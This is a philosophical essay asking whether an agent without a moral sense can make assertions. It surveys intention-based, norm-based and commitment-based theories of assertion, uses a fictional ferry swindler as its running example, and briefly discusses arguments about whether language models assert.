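# Whether an agent without a moral sense can make assertions

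## What assertion is, and what an amoral speaker lacks

An assertion is a speech act in which a speaker puts a proposition forward as true. Someone who tells a driver that the bridge is closed makes an assertion, as does a witness who testifies that she saw the defendant or a chemist who reports a boiling point. People learn much of what they know about distant places, the past and one another from assertions. Philosophers of language have several rival theories of what a speaker does in asserting something.

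An amoral agent pursues goals but lacks a moral sense, which is the capacity to grasp that acts are right or wrong and to be motivated by this. An immoral agent, by contrast, has a moral sense and acts against it. One reason to doubt that an amoral agent can assert is that many accounts of assertion use words that sound moral, such as responsibility, blame, respect for the hearer or giving one's word. If those words carry their moral meaning, an amoral agent might produce well-formed sentences without ever asserting anything. Its outputs would then be quasi-assertions, which inform hearers as assertions do but fail to meet some condition for assertion.

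### One sentence, five acts

A speaker can use the sentence "The bridge is closed" to assert, guess, joke, act or promise. A driver coming back from the river asserts it when she stops a stranger heading there and tells him. A passenger who notices that no cars are coming the other way only guesses it when someone asks him to guess why. His guess can be sincere even if he doesn't believe it, as long as he has some reason to think it true. A father is joking when his toddler lies down across a footbridge and he announces it to the family behind them. An actor who recites the line on stage plays a man who asserts it, but doesn't invite the audience to believe anything about a bridge. A county engineer promises to close the bridge when a repair crew asks her for an empty road on Sunday and she answers, "Sunday, the bridge is closed."

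Promising is the hardest of these to distinguish from asserting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, the usual view is that the engineer commits herself to making something happen, whereas the driver commits herself to a fact that does not depend on what she does next. Some philosophers think the engineer also asserts, since people would say she had lied if she did not believe the bridge would be closed.

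The logician Gottlob Frege gave the standard description of such cases. The words express a content, and the speaker uses them with a certain force. Force can be absent even from a serious remark. A driver who says "If the bridge is closed, we'll take the ferry" has not asserted that the bridge is closed. No special form of words guarantees force, because actors, jokers and liars can use any form that honest speakers use.

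"Puts forward as true" is therefore only a starting definition. A guess also puts its content forward as true in a weak sense, and so does an obsolete label on a bottle. Assertion requires a stronger sense, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory of assertion has to explain. Theories explain it by adding a condition, and whether an amoral speaker can make assertions depends on which condition they add.

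The driver's remark that the bridge is closed also illustrates several terms that people confuse in everyday talk. The remark is accurate if the bridge is closed. She is truthful if she tends to say only what she believes, and on the usual view this remark is sincere if she believes it. She lies if she asserts it while believing it false, though some definitions also require an intention to deceive. If she says the bridge is closed because she wants the road to herself, and believes it is open when the police closed it ten minutes ago, her lie is accurate. A speaker can also mislead through insinuation, suggestion or silence without saying anything untrue; the Prindle Institute distinguishes misleading from lying in discussing how US Supreme Court nominees answered senators' questions about abortion law. Alexander Pruss (2011) challenges the usual definitions in *Sincerely Asserting What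 You Do Not Believe*, offering cases meant to show that a person can sincerely assert what she does not believe, and can assert what she believes false without lying.

### Four things an amoral speaker might lack

"No sense of right and wrong" can describe at least four conditions.

- An agent may lack moral concepts. It cannot think of an act as wrong at all, as opposed to forbidden, costly or unpopular.
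- An agent may lack moral knowledge. It has the concept of wrongness but does not know which acts are wrong.
- An agent may lack moral motivation or feeling. It knows that an act is wrong and the knowledge leaves it cold.
- An agent may lack moral responsibility. Blame would be out of place, whatever the agent knows or feels.

A moral sense involves both understanding morality and being moved by it. Concepts and knowledge belong to the first part, and motivation belongs to the second. Responsibility is a standing that an agent has among other agents, and many philosophers think it depends on concepts, knowledge and motivation.

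A swindler who sells tickets for a ferry that does not exist may be able to say that fraud is wrong, explain why robbing a pensioner is worse than robbing a bank, and predict correctly who will be outraged, though none of this matters to her. She seems to have the moral concepts and knowledge and to lack only the motivation, and most of her victims would readily blame her. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* defends a different reading of psychopaths, the real people who resemble her. On this view, they can state moral rules but do not appreciate them, and they use moral words as if in inverted commas, to manipulate others or to fit in. That lack of appreciation matches a legal test for insanity, so the swindler would not be responsible either. The two readings disagree about how much else a person without moral feeling lacks. Neither gives any reason to doubt that she understands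 the sentence "The ferry leaves at nine". Anyone who holds that she cannot assert it has to explain whether she lacks the concepts, the knowledge, the motivation or the appreciation, and why a remark about a timetable requires it.

### Moral norms and other norms

A norm is a standard by which an act can be correct or incorrect, and most norms have nothing to do with morality. A chess player who moves a bishop straight up the board breaks a rule but does nothing immoral. Rules of that kind are constitutive norms, which make an activity what it is. A walker who leaves her coat at home when it looks like rain violates a norm of prudence. A detective who settles on a suspect before looking at the evidence violates a norm of good inquiry, which philosophers call an epistemic norm. Moral norms seem to differ from conventional rules in that nobody has the authority to suspend them. IEET, an institute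 for the ethics of technology, gives the example of a lecturer who tells students that they may torture one another for a classroom exercise. The students would balk because his permission doesn't make torture acceptable.

An amoral person can follow non-moral norms. She can play chess by the rules because she likes winning and knows that people won't play again with someone who cheats. So if the norms of assertion are like the rules of a game or the standards of inquiry, we don't yet have a reason to think she can't make assertions.

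On the best-known proposal, the rules of assertion are separate from moral rules. Timothy Williamson holds that a single constitutive rule governs assertion: one must assert *p* only if one knows *p*. His rivals propose truth, justified belief or plain belief in place of knowledge. Each of these rules concerns the speaker's relation to a proposition, and none refers to right or wrong. Moral rules apply to assertions only in the way they apply to every other act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the same remark can satisfy one sort of rule and break the other: a man who betrays a secret may satisfy the norm of assertion but act wrongly, while a man who lies to save a life breaks the norm but acts well.

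Williamson compares a false assertion to cheating at a game, which sounds like a moral accusation. McKinnon argues that the comparison confuses the norm of a practice with its aim. A footballer who shoots wide fails to achieve the aim of the game but doesn't break its rules, and a speaker who says something false on excellent evidence may be in the same position.

Some philosophers link the norms of assertion or inquiry to morality. Frank Hindriks tried to derive the knowledge rule from the idea that assertions express beliefs. Ball replies that the derivation uses "must" in two different senses, and that even a successful repair would yield a restricted moral norm, which he thinks inferior to Williamson's general rule. Philosophers also disagree about where the norms of inquiry get their authority. Cowie and Greenberg (2018), in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, consider the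 answer that the authority of evidence has no further ground. Weber (2024), in *An argument for moral evidentialism*, argues that people ought morally to believe only what their evidence suggests. If he is right, the boundary between inquiry and morality is not sharp, and an amoral speaker who ignores the evidence breaks a moral rule. It would still not follow that she must understand the rule as a moral one before she can assert.

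### The argument

The case against amoral assertion has a simple form.

1. Assertion requires condition C.
2. C requires a moral sense.
3. So an amoral agent cannot assert.

The argument is valid, so each version of it succeeds if both premises are true on the same reading of C. Suppose C is answering for what one says. If that means risking that people stop listening, the first premise is easy to believe, but the second looks false because a purely selfish speaker runs that risk too. If it means deserving moral blame, the second premise becomes much more plausible, but the first becomes controversial.

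In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) develops a similar argument about language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text and usually trained further to answer as assistants. He argues that a speaker can assert only if it can pass on knowledge in the way that the best human assertions do. This requires an ability to cooperate in conversation, which in turn requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give the other party's conversational goal its proper weight and to act accordingly. He concludes that present-day models cannot assert because they are incapable of such respect.

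One objection is that small children assert things all day and are not cooperative speakers in this demanding sense. Almotahari answers that children assert in the everyday sense of the word, while he reserves it for one particular way of transmitting knowledge. He grants that this is partly a decision about terminology, and a reader who thinks that a four-year-old's "The dog's on the sofa" is a full assertion will not find his first step very persuasive. His condition is also less clearly moral than it may seem. Respect, as he defines it, is not always moral, and he borrows the example of a boxer who respects his opponent's left hook. His evidence that models lack respect is that users owe a model nothing when they close the window mid-answer, whereas they would owe respect to anything that respected them. But this tests what others owe the speaker, and the ferry swindler could be wronged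 like anyone else, so it gives no reason to think that she cannot assert.

### Mentioning, being subject to, and grasping a moral standard

A theory of assertion can involve morality in three ways: it may mention a moral standard in its definition of assertion, subject speakers to a moral standard, or require speakers to grasp one. Only the third directly excludes amoral speakers.

Pruss (2024), in *Assertion, lying, promises and social contract*, suggests a definition of assertion that includes a moral notion. A person asserts something if he intentionally utters words that he knows both his hearer and a reasonable person would take as an assertion, and fails to make a reasonable effort to find a way of clarifying that he is not asserting. Pruss remarks that "reasonable effort" is a morally loaded notion. He imagines a house with a voice control system that opens a window when someone says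 that a donkey would make a better president than a certain politician. The owner says it only to let in some air, in front of a guest who takes it for his opinion. An amoral owner can still meet Pruss's definition. He can know how the guest will take his words, since that is a fact about her, and he asserts because he does not care whether she misunderstands and so makes no effort to clarify.

A speaker can also be subject to a standard without understanding it, as a tourist is subject to parking rules he has never heard of. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American pragmatist, held that an asserter becomes liable to "the penalties of the social law", or at any rate of the moral law, if what he says is false and he has no good excuse. Read literally, this places every asserter under a moral standard. To exclude amoral speakers, it needs another premise, that moral standards bind only those who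 can understand them. That premise is plausible for wasps, which nobody holds to the moral law, but it is not obvious for cleverer creatures. Practical Ethics' *what intelligent alien life can tell us about morality* (2010) raises the possibility of intelligent aliens who would be entirely outside morality. If such aliens existed and asserting meant coming under the moral law, they could not assert, however well they spoke.

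In *Could a perfect act-utilitarian make assertions?*, Pruss (2008) tries out an argument that she could not, without endorsing it. An act-utilitarian thinks that the right act is always the one with the best consequences, and a perfect one always follows that rule. According to the argument, asserting is a practice with its own norms, and anyone who takes part in it accepts that those norms apply to her. A perfect act-utilitarian accepts only the rule about consequences, so she never asserts. A commenter replied that a speaker need only present herself as accepting the norms. Pruss doubted this, because someone who thinks that promises bind nobody cannot take herself to be giving anyone a right by promising.

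The speaker in this example clearly has a moral sense. She fails to assert because she does not accept a norm of truth or knowledge. An amoral agent who did accept that norm, as a chess player accepts the rules, would not fail for that reason. Pruss does say that a promiser must take her promise to bind her morally, but to use his argument against amoral speakers, someone would have to show that asserting is like promising in that respect.

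### Four candidates for condition C

Philosophers have proposed four main conditions that could stand in for C. The first is that a speaker must have certain beliefs and intentions, typically the intention that the hearer come to believe what she says. The second is that she must commit herself to its truth, so that she has to defend or withdraw the claim if challenged. The third is that others must be able to penalize her for speaking improperly. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue from this condition in *AI assertion* that language models do not assert. The fourth, from the assurance view, is that she must give the hearer her word, and with it a reason to believe her.

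The choice affects what hearers can do with what they hear. Almotahari borrows a distinction between informants, who tell people things, and indicators, such as a reliable clock, from which people can read things off. A hearer can ask an informant how she knows and hold her to her answer, but can only check whether a clock keeps good time. An amoral alien that sent reports of its home planet might be an informant or a very elaborate indicator, depending on C. A macaque's call can be a reliable signal without being an assertion. Since lying means asserting what one believes false, a creature that cannot assert cannot lie, although it may still mislead.

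Machines make the question practical. Bell (2026) observes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that AI systems now act much like human experts and advisors in many situations. In 1950 Alan Turing listed things that critics said no machine would ever do. His list, quoted in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, includes "tell right from wrong" and "use words properly" as separate items. If some condition C makes the argument sound, a machine that cannot tell right from wrong also cannot fully use words properly, even to report that a bridge is closed.

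## Intention and belief

Someone who tells a stranger that the bridge is closed usually believes it and wants him to believe it too. According to one family of theories, attitudes like these make her remark an assertion. If one of these theories is right, condition C in the argument against amoral assertion is a set of beliefs and intentions, and an amoral speaker can make assertions as long as she can have them.

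### Three intentions

Most of these theories go back to the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguishes two uses of "to mean". If a patient's spots mean measles, he has measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken and it isn't. The rings have this meaning because people mean something by them, and Grice wanted to explain what that involves.

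Telling someone something takes more than intending them to believe it. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to believe that the other man did it, but he hasn't told her anything. Making the intention obvious isn't enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but he is showing her that John is dead rather than telling her. Grice finds the missing element by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of a man's wife being too familiar with another man will make him suspicious even if he comes across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will have that effect only if he thinks the person who drew it meant to inform him of something and wasn't just doodling.

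Grice did not offer this as a definition of assertion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns it into one. A speaker asserts *p* if there is a hearer such that:

1. she intends her utterance to make the hearer believe *p*;
2. she intends the hearer to recognise that she intends this;
3. she intends the hearer to believe *p* at least partly because of this recognition.

The ferry swindler satisfies all three clauses when she tells a pensioner that her nonexistent ferry leaves at nine. She wants him to believe it because otherwise he won't buy a ticket. She wants him to realise that she is telling him so, because her word is his only evidence. She also expects him to take her word as a reason to believe it, since people who sell tickets usually know the timetable. To form these intentions, she needs a goal, a plan, and the ability to predict fairly well what the pensioner knows and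 will infer. She doesn't need to think that she owes him the truth, or even to have a concept of owing. Grice's later work on conversation relies on a Cooperative Principle, but this analysis doesn't require her to cooperate with anyone.

Giving a hearer a reason to believe something doesn't require a moral sense. Grice imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises that a special grunt is meant to make him blush. The grunt doesn't mean anything, because recognising the intention causes the blush without giving the man a reason for it. A speaker therefore has to aim at an effect that is in some sense within the hearer's control, such as a belief he can refuse to form. The swindler has to take this into account, but she can treat the pensioner's judgment as just another obstacle to getting his money. He may believe her because he thinks she is honest, which is a moral opinion, but she only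 needs to foresee that he will expect her words to match the facts.

### Expressing a belief

P. F. Strawson found a gap in the analysis. Suppose a man knows that his neighbour is secretly watching him, and the neighbour thinks he hasn't been noticed. The man drags a barrier across the road to the bridge. He expects the neighbour to see that the barrier is there to make the neighbour think the bridge is closed, and to reason that the man would not go to this trouble unless it was. All three intentions are present, but the man hides that he meant to be seen, and he hasn't told the neighbour anything. Strawson proposed a fourth intention, that the hearer recognise the third, but a speaker can then hide that one instead.

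John Searle's solution was an intention that refers to itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a speaker intends to be understood through the hearer's recognition of that very intention. Searle also thought that Grice had chosen the wrong goal, because an asserter has to aim at being understood but need not aim at being believed.

Kent Bach and Robert M. Harnish based their 1979 definition of assertion on reflexive intentions of this kind. A speaker asserts *p* if she expresses the belief that *p* and the intention that the hearer believe *p*. To express an attitude, in their sense, is to intend, reflexively, that the hearer take one's utterance as a reason to think one has that attitude. A liar can therefore express a belief she does not hold.

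The swindler also meets this definition. She intends the pensioner to take her words as a reason to think that she believes the ferry leaves at nine and that she wants him to believe it. The definition doesn't require her to have or express goodwill. Its demand for openness covers only her intention to communicate, so it doesn't require honesty. She meets it by making plain that she wants him to believe there is a ferry, even though she hides the fact that there isn't one.

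Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected that an intention that contains itself has endless content, which no human being could grasp. François Recanati replied in part by dropping the self-reference and requiring only that the speaker have no hidden intentions of the troublesome sort. An amoral agent can meet that requirement by not having such intentions.

### Deciding what to say

In *Problems of the Self*, Bernard Williams describes a machine that collects information through sensors, makes something like inferences from it, and prints out its conclusions, distinguishing them from hypotheses. He accepts that such a machine could know when an aircraft leaves, but thinks that its inner states would fall short of beliefs and that it would make assertions only in an impoverished sense. The machine's inner state leads directly to its printout, and if it prints something else, it has broken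 down, whereas a person can keep quiet about what she believes or assert the opposite. Williams argues that our concept of assertion is tied to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe".

On this account, a speaker can make assertions only if she can choose between saying what she believes and saying something else. The machine does not meet this requirement because it cannot be insincere. The swindler meets it fully, because lacking a conscience affects only how he uses that ability.

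Believing does not seem to require a moral sense. Williams holds that beliefs aim at truth, by which he mainly means that someone who recognises that a belief of hers is false thereby gives it up. She doesn't do this out of respect for a standard, and she can't avoid it by an act of will. The swindler might sell more tickets if she sincerely believed in her ferry, but she can't make herself believe in it by deciding to. Her beliefs depend on the evidence whether or not she cares about right and wrong.

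Williams returned to the subject in "Truth, Assertion, and Belief", a chapter of *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). There he says that in a standard assertion, a speaker utters a sentence that means *p* and thereby either expresses her belief that *p* or intends the hearer to take it that she believes *p*. The definition has two parts because he thinks sincere assertion is the simpler act. People are disposed to say what they believe, and they have to suppress this disposition to mislead someone. This fits his earlier view if the ability to hold back is what matters, since a speaker who blurts out a remark may have that ability without using it.

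Williams also writes in the chapter that when people catch a speaker saying something he believes to be untrue, they will often criticise him and, in an extreme case, shame him, "if he is capable of being shamed". Williams thus allows for people who assert things and have no shame.

### Objections

People sometimes assert things with no hope of being believed. For example, a suspect who has repeatedly told a detective that he was at home may say it again, knowing that she won't be convinced. On Grice's analysis he asserts nothing, because he can hardly intend to produce a belief that he knows he cannot produce. Double bluffs are also a problem for the analysis, because the speaker wants the hearer to believe the opposite of what she says. She might truthfully tell a distrustful rival that a bridge is closed so that he will conclude it is open and drive there.

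Assertions of the obvious raise a similar problem. Williams gives the example of an adult who says "The cat just jumped off the wall" to a child who has just seen the cat jump. The adult is giving the child words for something he already believes, not informing him of it, and children learn to talk partly from remarks like this. Williams therefore thinks that a definition of assertion should not include the aim of informing the hearer.

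His own definition covers the adult, the child, and an innocent suspect, who expresses what he believes and may have stopped caring whether anyone accepts it. It fits a guilty suspect less well if he knows that the detective knows he is lying, because he isn't expressing a belief and doesn't expect her to think he has one. Max Black and Donald Davidson suggested that an asserter represents herself as believing what she says, which seems true of the guilty suspect. But an actor also represents himself as believing his lines, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the relevant sense of "represent" is hard to specify. These revisions matter little for amoral speakers, because the stonewalling suspect lacks a hope about his hearer, and a suspect without a moral sense can repeat a denial as well as anyone else.

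Other assertions have no particular hearer, or no hearer at all. A theory based on intention can easily account for an engineer's notice at the bridge, because she intends whoever comes along to believe it. It can also account for an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which Bill says that the station is closed without noticing that Lisa has left the room. He has failed to tell her, but he has still asserted it, and he meant her to believe him. A private diary is harder to explain. One could treat the diarist's future self as the hearer, but this seems artificial when she never expects to read the entry again. Under Williams's definition, the entry can be an assertion without a hearer, as long as she believes what she writes.

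A more serious objection is that these conditions demand too much of ordinary speakers, especially children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion* point out that philosophers reached these definitions only through detailed analysis and still disagree about them, so ordinary speakers are unlikely to have exactly the intentions described. The *Notes* also mention autistic speakers who clearly make assertions but fail false-belief tests, which check whether a person understands that others can have false beliefs. On the interpretation given there, these speakers do not understand what it is to believe something, so they cannot intend anyone to believe anything. Small children present the same difficulty if they can say that the dog is on the sofa before they understand that other people have beliefs.

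Grice anticipated part of this charge and denied that he was filling conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Speakers seldom formulate their intentions. We assume that a speaker intends to convey what people normally convey with her words unless we have a good reason to think otherwise. We interpret other behaviour in much the same way. When a man puts a cigarette in his mouth and reaches into his pocket, we assume that he wants a light. This answers the complaint about complexity well, since people often act on intentions that they would struggle to describe. But it doesn't help with a speaker who has no concept of belief, because she cannot intend, even tacitly, what she cannot conceive of.

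Williams's later definition more easily allows that young children make assertions. A child can say what she believes without thinking about anyone else's mind, and only insincere assertion requires such thought. His earlier condition makes it harder to count young children, because a child who is too young to hold anything back or to say what she doesn't believe seems rather like his machine.

If the charge is correct, Grice's conditions wrongly exclude some speakers for not understanding belief, which is different from not understanding wrongness. A child who can't work out what a playmate falsely believes may still be upset when someone hits the playmate. The swindler keeps close track of what her victims believe but doesn't care what happens to them.

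### Assertions and directives

Philosophers also disagree about how assertions differ from directives, which include orders, requests and advice. Some think the difference is the speaker's intention, because an asserter wants to change what the hearer believes, while someone who gives an order wants to change what the hearer does. Others think the difference is in the norms that apply, so that an assertion should meet a standard such as truth or knowledge, while an order requires the speaker to have authority over the hearer. If norms make the difference, one of them could be moral.

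Schiller (2025), in *Directing Thought*, explains assertion by the speaker's intentions rather than by norms. One of his arguments is that if we keep a speaker's intentions fixed and vary everything else, what she communicates stays the same. On his account, norms come afterwards, as consequences of the act or through social pressure on the people who perform it, so the swindler has made her assertion before any question arises of what she should have said.

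Schiller also argues that, on one intention-based account, assertions are themselves directives. He relies on Robert Stalnaker's idea that a conversation has a common ground, which consists of what the participants accept for the purposes of the conversation. For example, Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man's glass contains Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because he doesn't want to interrupt. For this practical reason, he accepts that the man is drinking a martini without believing it. If asserters aim at acceptance of this sort, they are asking their hearers to act as though something is true. Schiller uses this to explain assertions by speakers who don't mind whether anyone believes them. A guest who says "I'm quite hungry" and gets a sandwich has succeeded even if his host doubts that he is hungry.

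Guesses and ironic remarks can change the common ground in the same way, so an aim of this kind does not by itself distinguish assertions from them. Schiller replies that his thesis does not require it to do so. He claims only that every assertion is a directive of this sort, and he can allow that a full assertion has other features. One of those features might be a norm, so his argument does not entirely rule out the rival view.

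Williams is sceptical of the comparison with authority. A person who receives an order from someone with no authority over him may have no reason to obey it. A hearer who distrusts an assertion doubts either that the speaker believes it or that her belief is true, and we can explain both doubts without a special norm of authority.

An amoral speaker can make assertions on either view. Authority may be partly a moral matter, if it includes a right to be obeyed, but truth and knowledge are not moral standards. If Schiller is right, assertions also depend on practical reasoning about means and ends, which the swindler already uses in her work.

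If assertion is a matter of intention and belief, the second premise of the argument against amoral speakers is false, because an agent can have the required attitudes without a moral sense. Someone who doubts that a machine can assert must then show that it has no beliefs to express or no intentions towards its hearers. Philosophers dispute both points about language models. A device that lacks both beliefs and intentions may still convey something that people intend. Grice was inclined to say that a traffic light's change to red meant that the traffic was to stop. He thought this involved some reference to somebody's intentions, although it would be odd to say that anybody meant this by the change.

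## Commitment to the truth of what is said

When a driver tells a stranger that the bridge is closed, the stranger can complain to her if it is open, and he can expect an answer if he asks how she knows. Some philosophers think that facts like these, rather than the driver's intentions, make her remark an assertion. They define assertion either by a rule that speakers must follow or by a commitment that speakers take on. An amoral speaker can make assertions on these theories unless "must" and "commitment" have a moral meaning that she has to understand.

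### The knowledge rule

In *Knowing and asserting* (1996), Williamson proposed the knowledge rule, that one must assert *p* only if one knows *p*. He admitted that assertion might have no rules of its own, but assumed that it did to see what this would explain.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* surveys the evidence for the rule that we should assert only what we know. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true. The rule explains why, because nobody could know the whole sentence. Knowing the first half would make the second half false. People also respond to assertions by asking "How do you know?", even when the speaker hasn't claimed to know anything. And if someone asks whether the bridge is closed and we can't tell him, we say "I don't know", although he asked about the bridge, not about what we know. Many people think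 that a lottery ticket holder who hasn't heard the result shouldn't flatly assert that her ticket has lost, however long the odds. Many also think that she doesn't know it has lost.

Williamson's rule is that one must assert a proposition only if one knows it. He calls this rule constitutive, which means, as Ball explains in *Deriving the Norm of Assertion*, that it necessarily governs every assertion. Williamson also thinks that it governs nothing else. Together these claims define assertion as the speech act that this rule governs.

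A speaker who breaks the rule has still made an assertion. In *Constitutive Rules and Internal Criticism of Assertion*, Reinikainen gives the example of a liar, who asserts something she knows to be false. Likewise, a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football, which is why the referee can award a free kick. The ferry swindler knows she has no ferry, so she breaks the rule when she tells a pensioner that it leaves at nine, but she has still asserted it.

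The swindler may need some grasp of the norm of assertion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson holds that mastering assertion involves grasping its norm implicitly. To grasp it, she has to be able to tell knowing something from not knowing it, and she relies on this distinction in her work. She sells tickets to people who assume she knows the timetable, and she avoids anyone who works at the harbour.

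Many philosophers think Williamson's rule is too strict. Jennifer Lackey imagines Stella, a creationist teacher who tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't believe this, but she knows that the evidence supports it. She breaks the rule, since knowing something involves believing it. Yet most philosophers find her assertion appropriate, according to *Assertion and its Social Significance* (Cepollaro, Labinaz and Marsili 2019). Lackey would instead require that an assertion be reasonable to believe, which is not a moral standard either.

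A rule also may not be able to explain what assertion is. Ball, in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, compares the knowledge rule to a rule for castling in chess. A player may castle only if she has moved neither her king nor her rook. Someone who knew only this would know when castling is allowed, but not that the king moves two squares towards the rook and the rook crosses to its other side. Similarly, someone who knew only the knowledge rule might know when to assert without knowing what asserting is. Ball accepts the knowledge rule, but he thinks it makes most sense combined with the idea that a speaker commits herself to the truth of what she asserts.

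### What a speaker takes on

Ball's argument that asserters commit themselves to the truth of what they say starts from the fact that people can take assertions back. Suppose a driver says that the bridge is closed and later says "I take it back." She can't change the fact that she said it, so she must be cancelling something that her assertion produced and that still exists. Ball identifies this as her commitment. On his view, to commit oneself to something is to incur an obligation to ensure it. A promiser ensures it by acting, and an asserter by knowing that what she says is true.

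Robert Brandom instead describes the commitment as a responsibility to justify the claim if someone challenges it. He thinks an asserter also licenses her hearers to repeat the claim. If the stranger tells a friend that the bridge is closed and the friend asks how he knows, he can refer the friend to the driver.

Ball objects to both parts of this account. Suppose a birdwatcher says that there is a goldfinch in the yard and, when challenged, replies that she can see it. If someone challenges that too, she may have nothing more to offer, but she doesn't have to withdraw her claim. Ball also denies that a liar licenses her hearers to repeat what she says. A hearer who repeats the lie may have a good excuse, but Ball thinks he needs one only because he wasn't entitled to say it. Brandom can reply that a speaker can pass on an entitlement only if she has it herself. The swindler then doesn't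 give the pensioner a real licence to tell his wife about the ferry, but she still takes on the responsibility to justify what she said.

In William Alston's view, a speaker commits herself to the truth of a claim by knowingly laying herself open to blame or reproach if it is false. He holds that asserting the claim also requires presenting it explicitly. A man who says "My sister is a trapeze artist" commits himself to having a sister, but doesn't assert that he has one.

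Marsili, in *The definition of assertion* (2024), argues that assertion involves two kinds of commitment. A speaker is *accountable* for a claim if others may criticise her should it prove false. She has *discursive responsibility* for it if, when someone legitimately challenges it, she has to show that it is true or take it back. Marsili shows that a speaker can have one without the other. At a work dinner, a man says he bets that two absent colleagues are in bed together, although he knows that he never invited one and asked the other to stay late at the office. People may criticise him for the false suggestion when they find out, but if they ask how he knows, he can reply that he was only guessing. By contrast, a debater who agrees to defend eating children has to argue for her claims, but nobody may blame her for their falsity, because everyone knows that she doesn't mean them.

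Even both commitments together are not enough, as an example from Peter Pagin shows. Suppose someone says, "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed." He has agreed to defend the proposition and to accept criticism if it is false, but he doesn't seem to have asserted it. He could add "and Socrates did exist" without contradicting himself. Marsili therefore adds a condition. On his definition, a speaker asserts *p* if she

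1. utters an expression whose content is *p*,
2. thereby presents *p* as true, and
3. thereby undertakes both kinds of commitment to *p*.

In Marsili's sense, a speaker presents something as true if she performs an act that is correct only if the world is as she describes it. People who guess also do this, so the definition of assertion needs the commitments to exclude guesses. Someone who guesses that Jorge is in the shower is wrong if he isn't, but she doesn't have to answer if asked "Is that true?"

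The swindler clearly meets the first two conditions. She says that her ferry leaves at nine, and what she says is incorrect because there is no ferry. She also meets the third. She plans to be out of town by eight and will never have to answer for anything, but that doesn't cancel her commitment. Marsili distinguishes being open to criticism in principle from being somewhere critics can reach you. A man who makes a prank call from an isolated public phone may be sure that nobody will ever identify him, but people would be entitled to criticise him if they did.

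Marsili's treatment of excuses suggests that a person without a moral sense can be open to criticism in principle, even if she can't help how she is. He discusses a medieval man, Bodo, who says that the Sun goes round the Earth because the best science of his day supports it. All things considered, nobody should blame Bodo, but he needs an excuse only because he was responsible for the truth of what he said. If the swindler's condition excuses her in the same way, she too has made an assertion. This argument fails if her condition takes her outside the practice of holding people responsible altogether, as infancy might. But to show this, one would have to explain why a lack of moral feeling would remove her responsibility for claims about a timetable.

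### From claim to retraction

An ordinary exchange shows what these commitments involve. A driver tells a cyclist heading for the river that the bridge is closed. "Is it?" he says. "I crossed it this morning." He is questioning the truth of her claim, so she can't dismiss the question as easily as she could if she had only been guessing. She replies that she has just come from there and saw a barrier across the road. If the cyclist accepts this defence, she has met her responsibility. He could still ask whether the bridge is closed, but Marsili would call the question redundant, because they have already settled the answer.

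The cyclist knows about the barrier, though. The county put it there to keep lorries off, and everyone else goes round it. The driver has no other evidence, so she says, "Then I take it back. I don't know whether it's closed." She no longer has to defend the claim. But if she told another cyclist it was closed ten minutes ago and he turned back, he may still complain, because she was committed to the claim then.

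The swindler can go through the same steps. She tells the pensioner that the ferry leaves at nine, and when he asks how she knows, she shows him a timetable she printed herself. He points out that the harbour has no pier. She apologises, says she must have confused it with another harbour, and gives him back his money so that he won't call the police. Her evidence is false and her apology is insincere, but she has defended a claim and then withdrawn it. The pensioner can't demand that she keep defending it, and she would contradict herself if she repeated it.

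The swindler does all this to protect herself. Marsili points out that the risk of criticism gives a speaker an incentive to answer a challenge, which is different from an obligation to answer it. The swindler cares only about the incentive, but she may still have the obligation, just as a tenant who pays his rent only to avoid eviction still owes it.

### Is the "must" moral?

Williamson describes the "must" in his rule only as the kind of obligation characteristic of constitutive rules. If that obligation is moral, his rule makes morality part of the definition of assertion.

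Hindriks's attempt to derive the rule from the idea that assertions express beliefs also relies on a moral principle. Ball sets out the derivation as follows.

1. To assert *p* is, among other things, to express the belief that *p*.
2. In situations of normal trust, one must express a belief only if one has it.
3. So in those situations, one must assert *p* only if one believes *p*.
4. One must believe *p* only if one knows *p*.
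5. So in situations of normal trust, one must assert *p* only if one knows *p*.

Ball objects that "must" has different senses in the second and fourth steps. In the second it expresses a moral duty to be sincere with people who trust us, while in the fourth it expresses an epistemic standard for how a person manages her own beliefs, which would apply even if she never spoke to anyone. Suppose a man reads in his tea leaves that the bridge is closed, believes it, and tells a neighbour who trusts him. He has done his moral duty under the second step because he was sincere, but he has broken the epistemic standard in the fourth because he doesn't know that the bridge is closed. The premises therefore don't show that he has broken any single kind of obligation by asserting something he doesn't know.

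Ball suggests two ways to repair the argument. The first holds that an asserter expresses knowledge rather than belief, so she is sincere only if she knows what she asserts. This works only if knowledge is a state of mind that people can express, which many philosophers deny. The second holds that an asserter also expresses the intention that her hearer believe her. This repair assumes that people can learn something by being told it only when the speaker knows it, and that it is wrong to undermine others' efforts to believe only what they know. She then ought not to intend her hearer to believe something she doesn't know, and the tea-leaf reader would have wronged his neighbour. Ball finds both repairs valid but too narrow, because they cover only situations of normal trust.

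In a published reply, Hindriks and Barteld Kooi point out that an argument can use a word in two senses without being fallacious, and they say Ball hasn't shown why the difference matters here. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, thinks the burden of proof is theirs. If one premise contained a legal "must" and another a moral one, we would want to know how law and morality were related before accepting any conclusion. Greenberg seems right, because without such a link the tea-leaf reader remains a counterexample.

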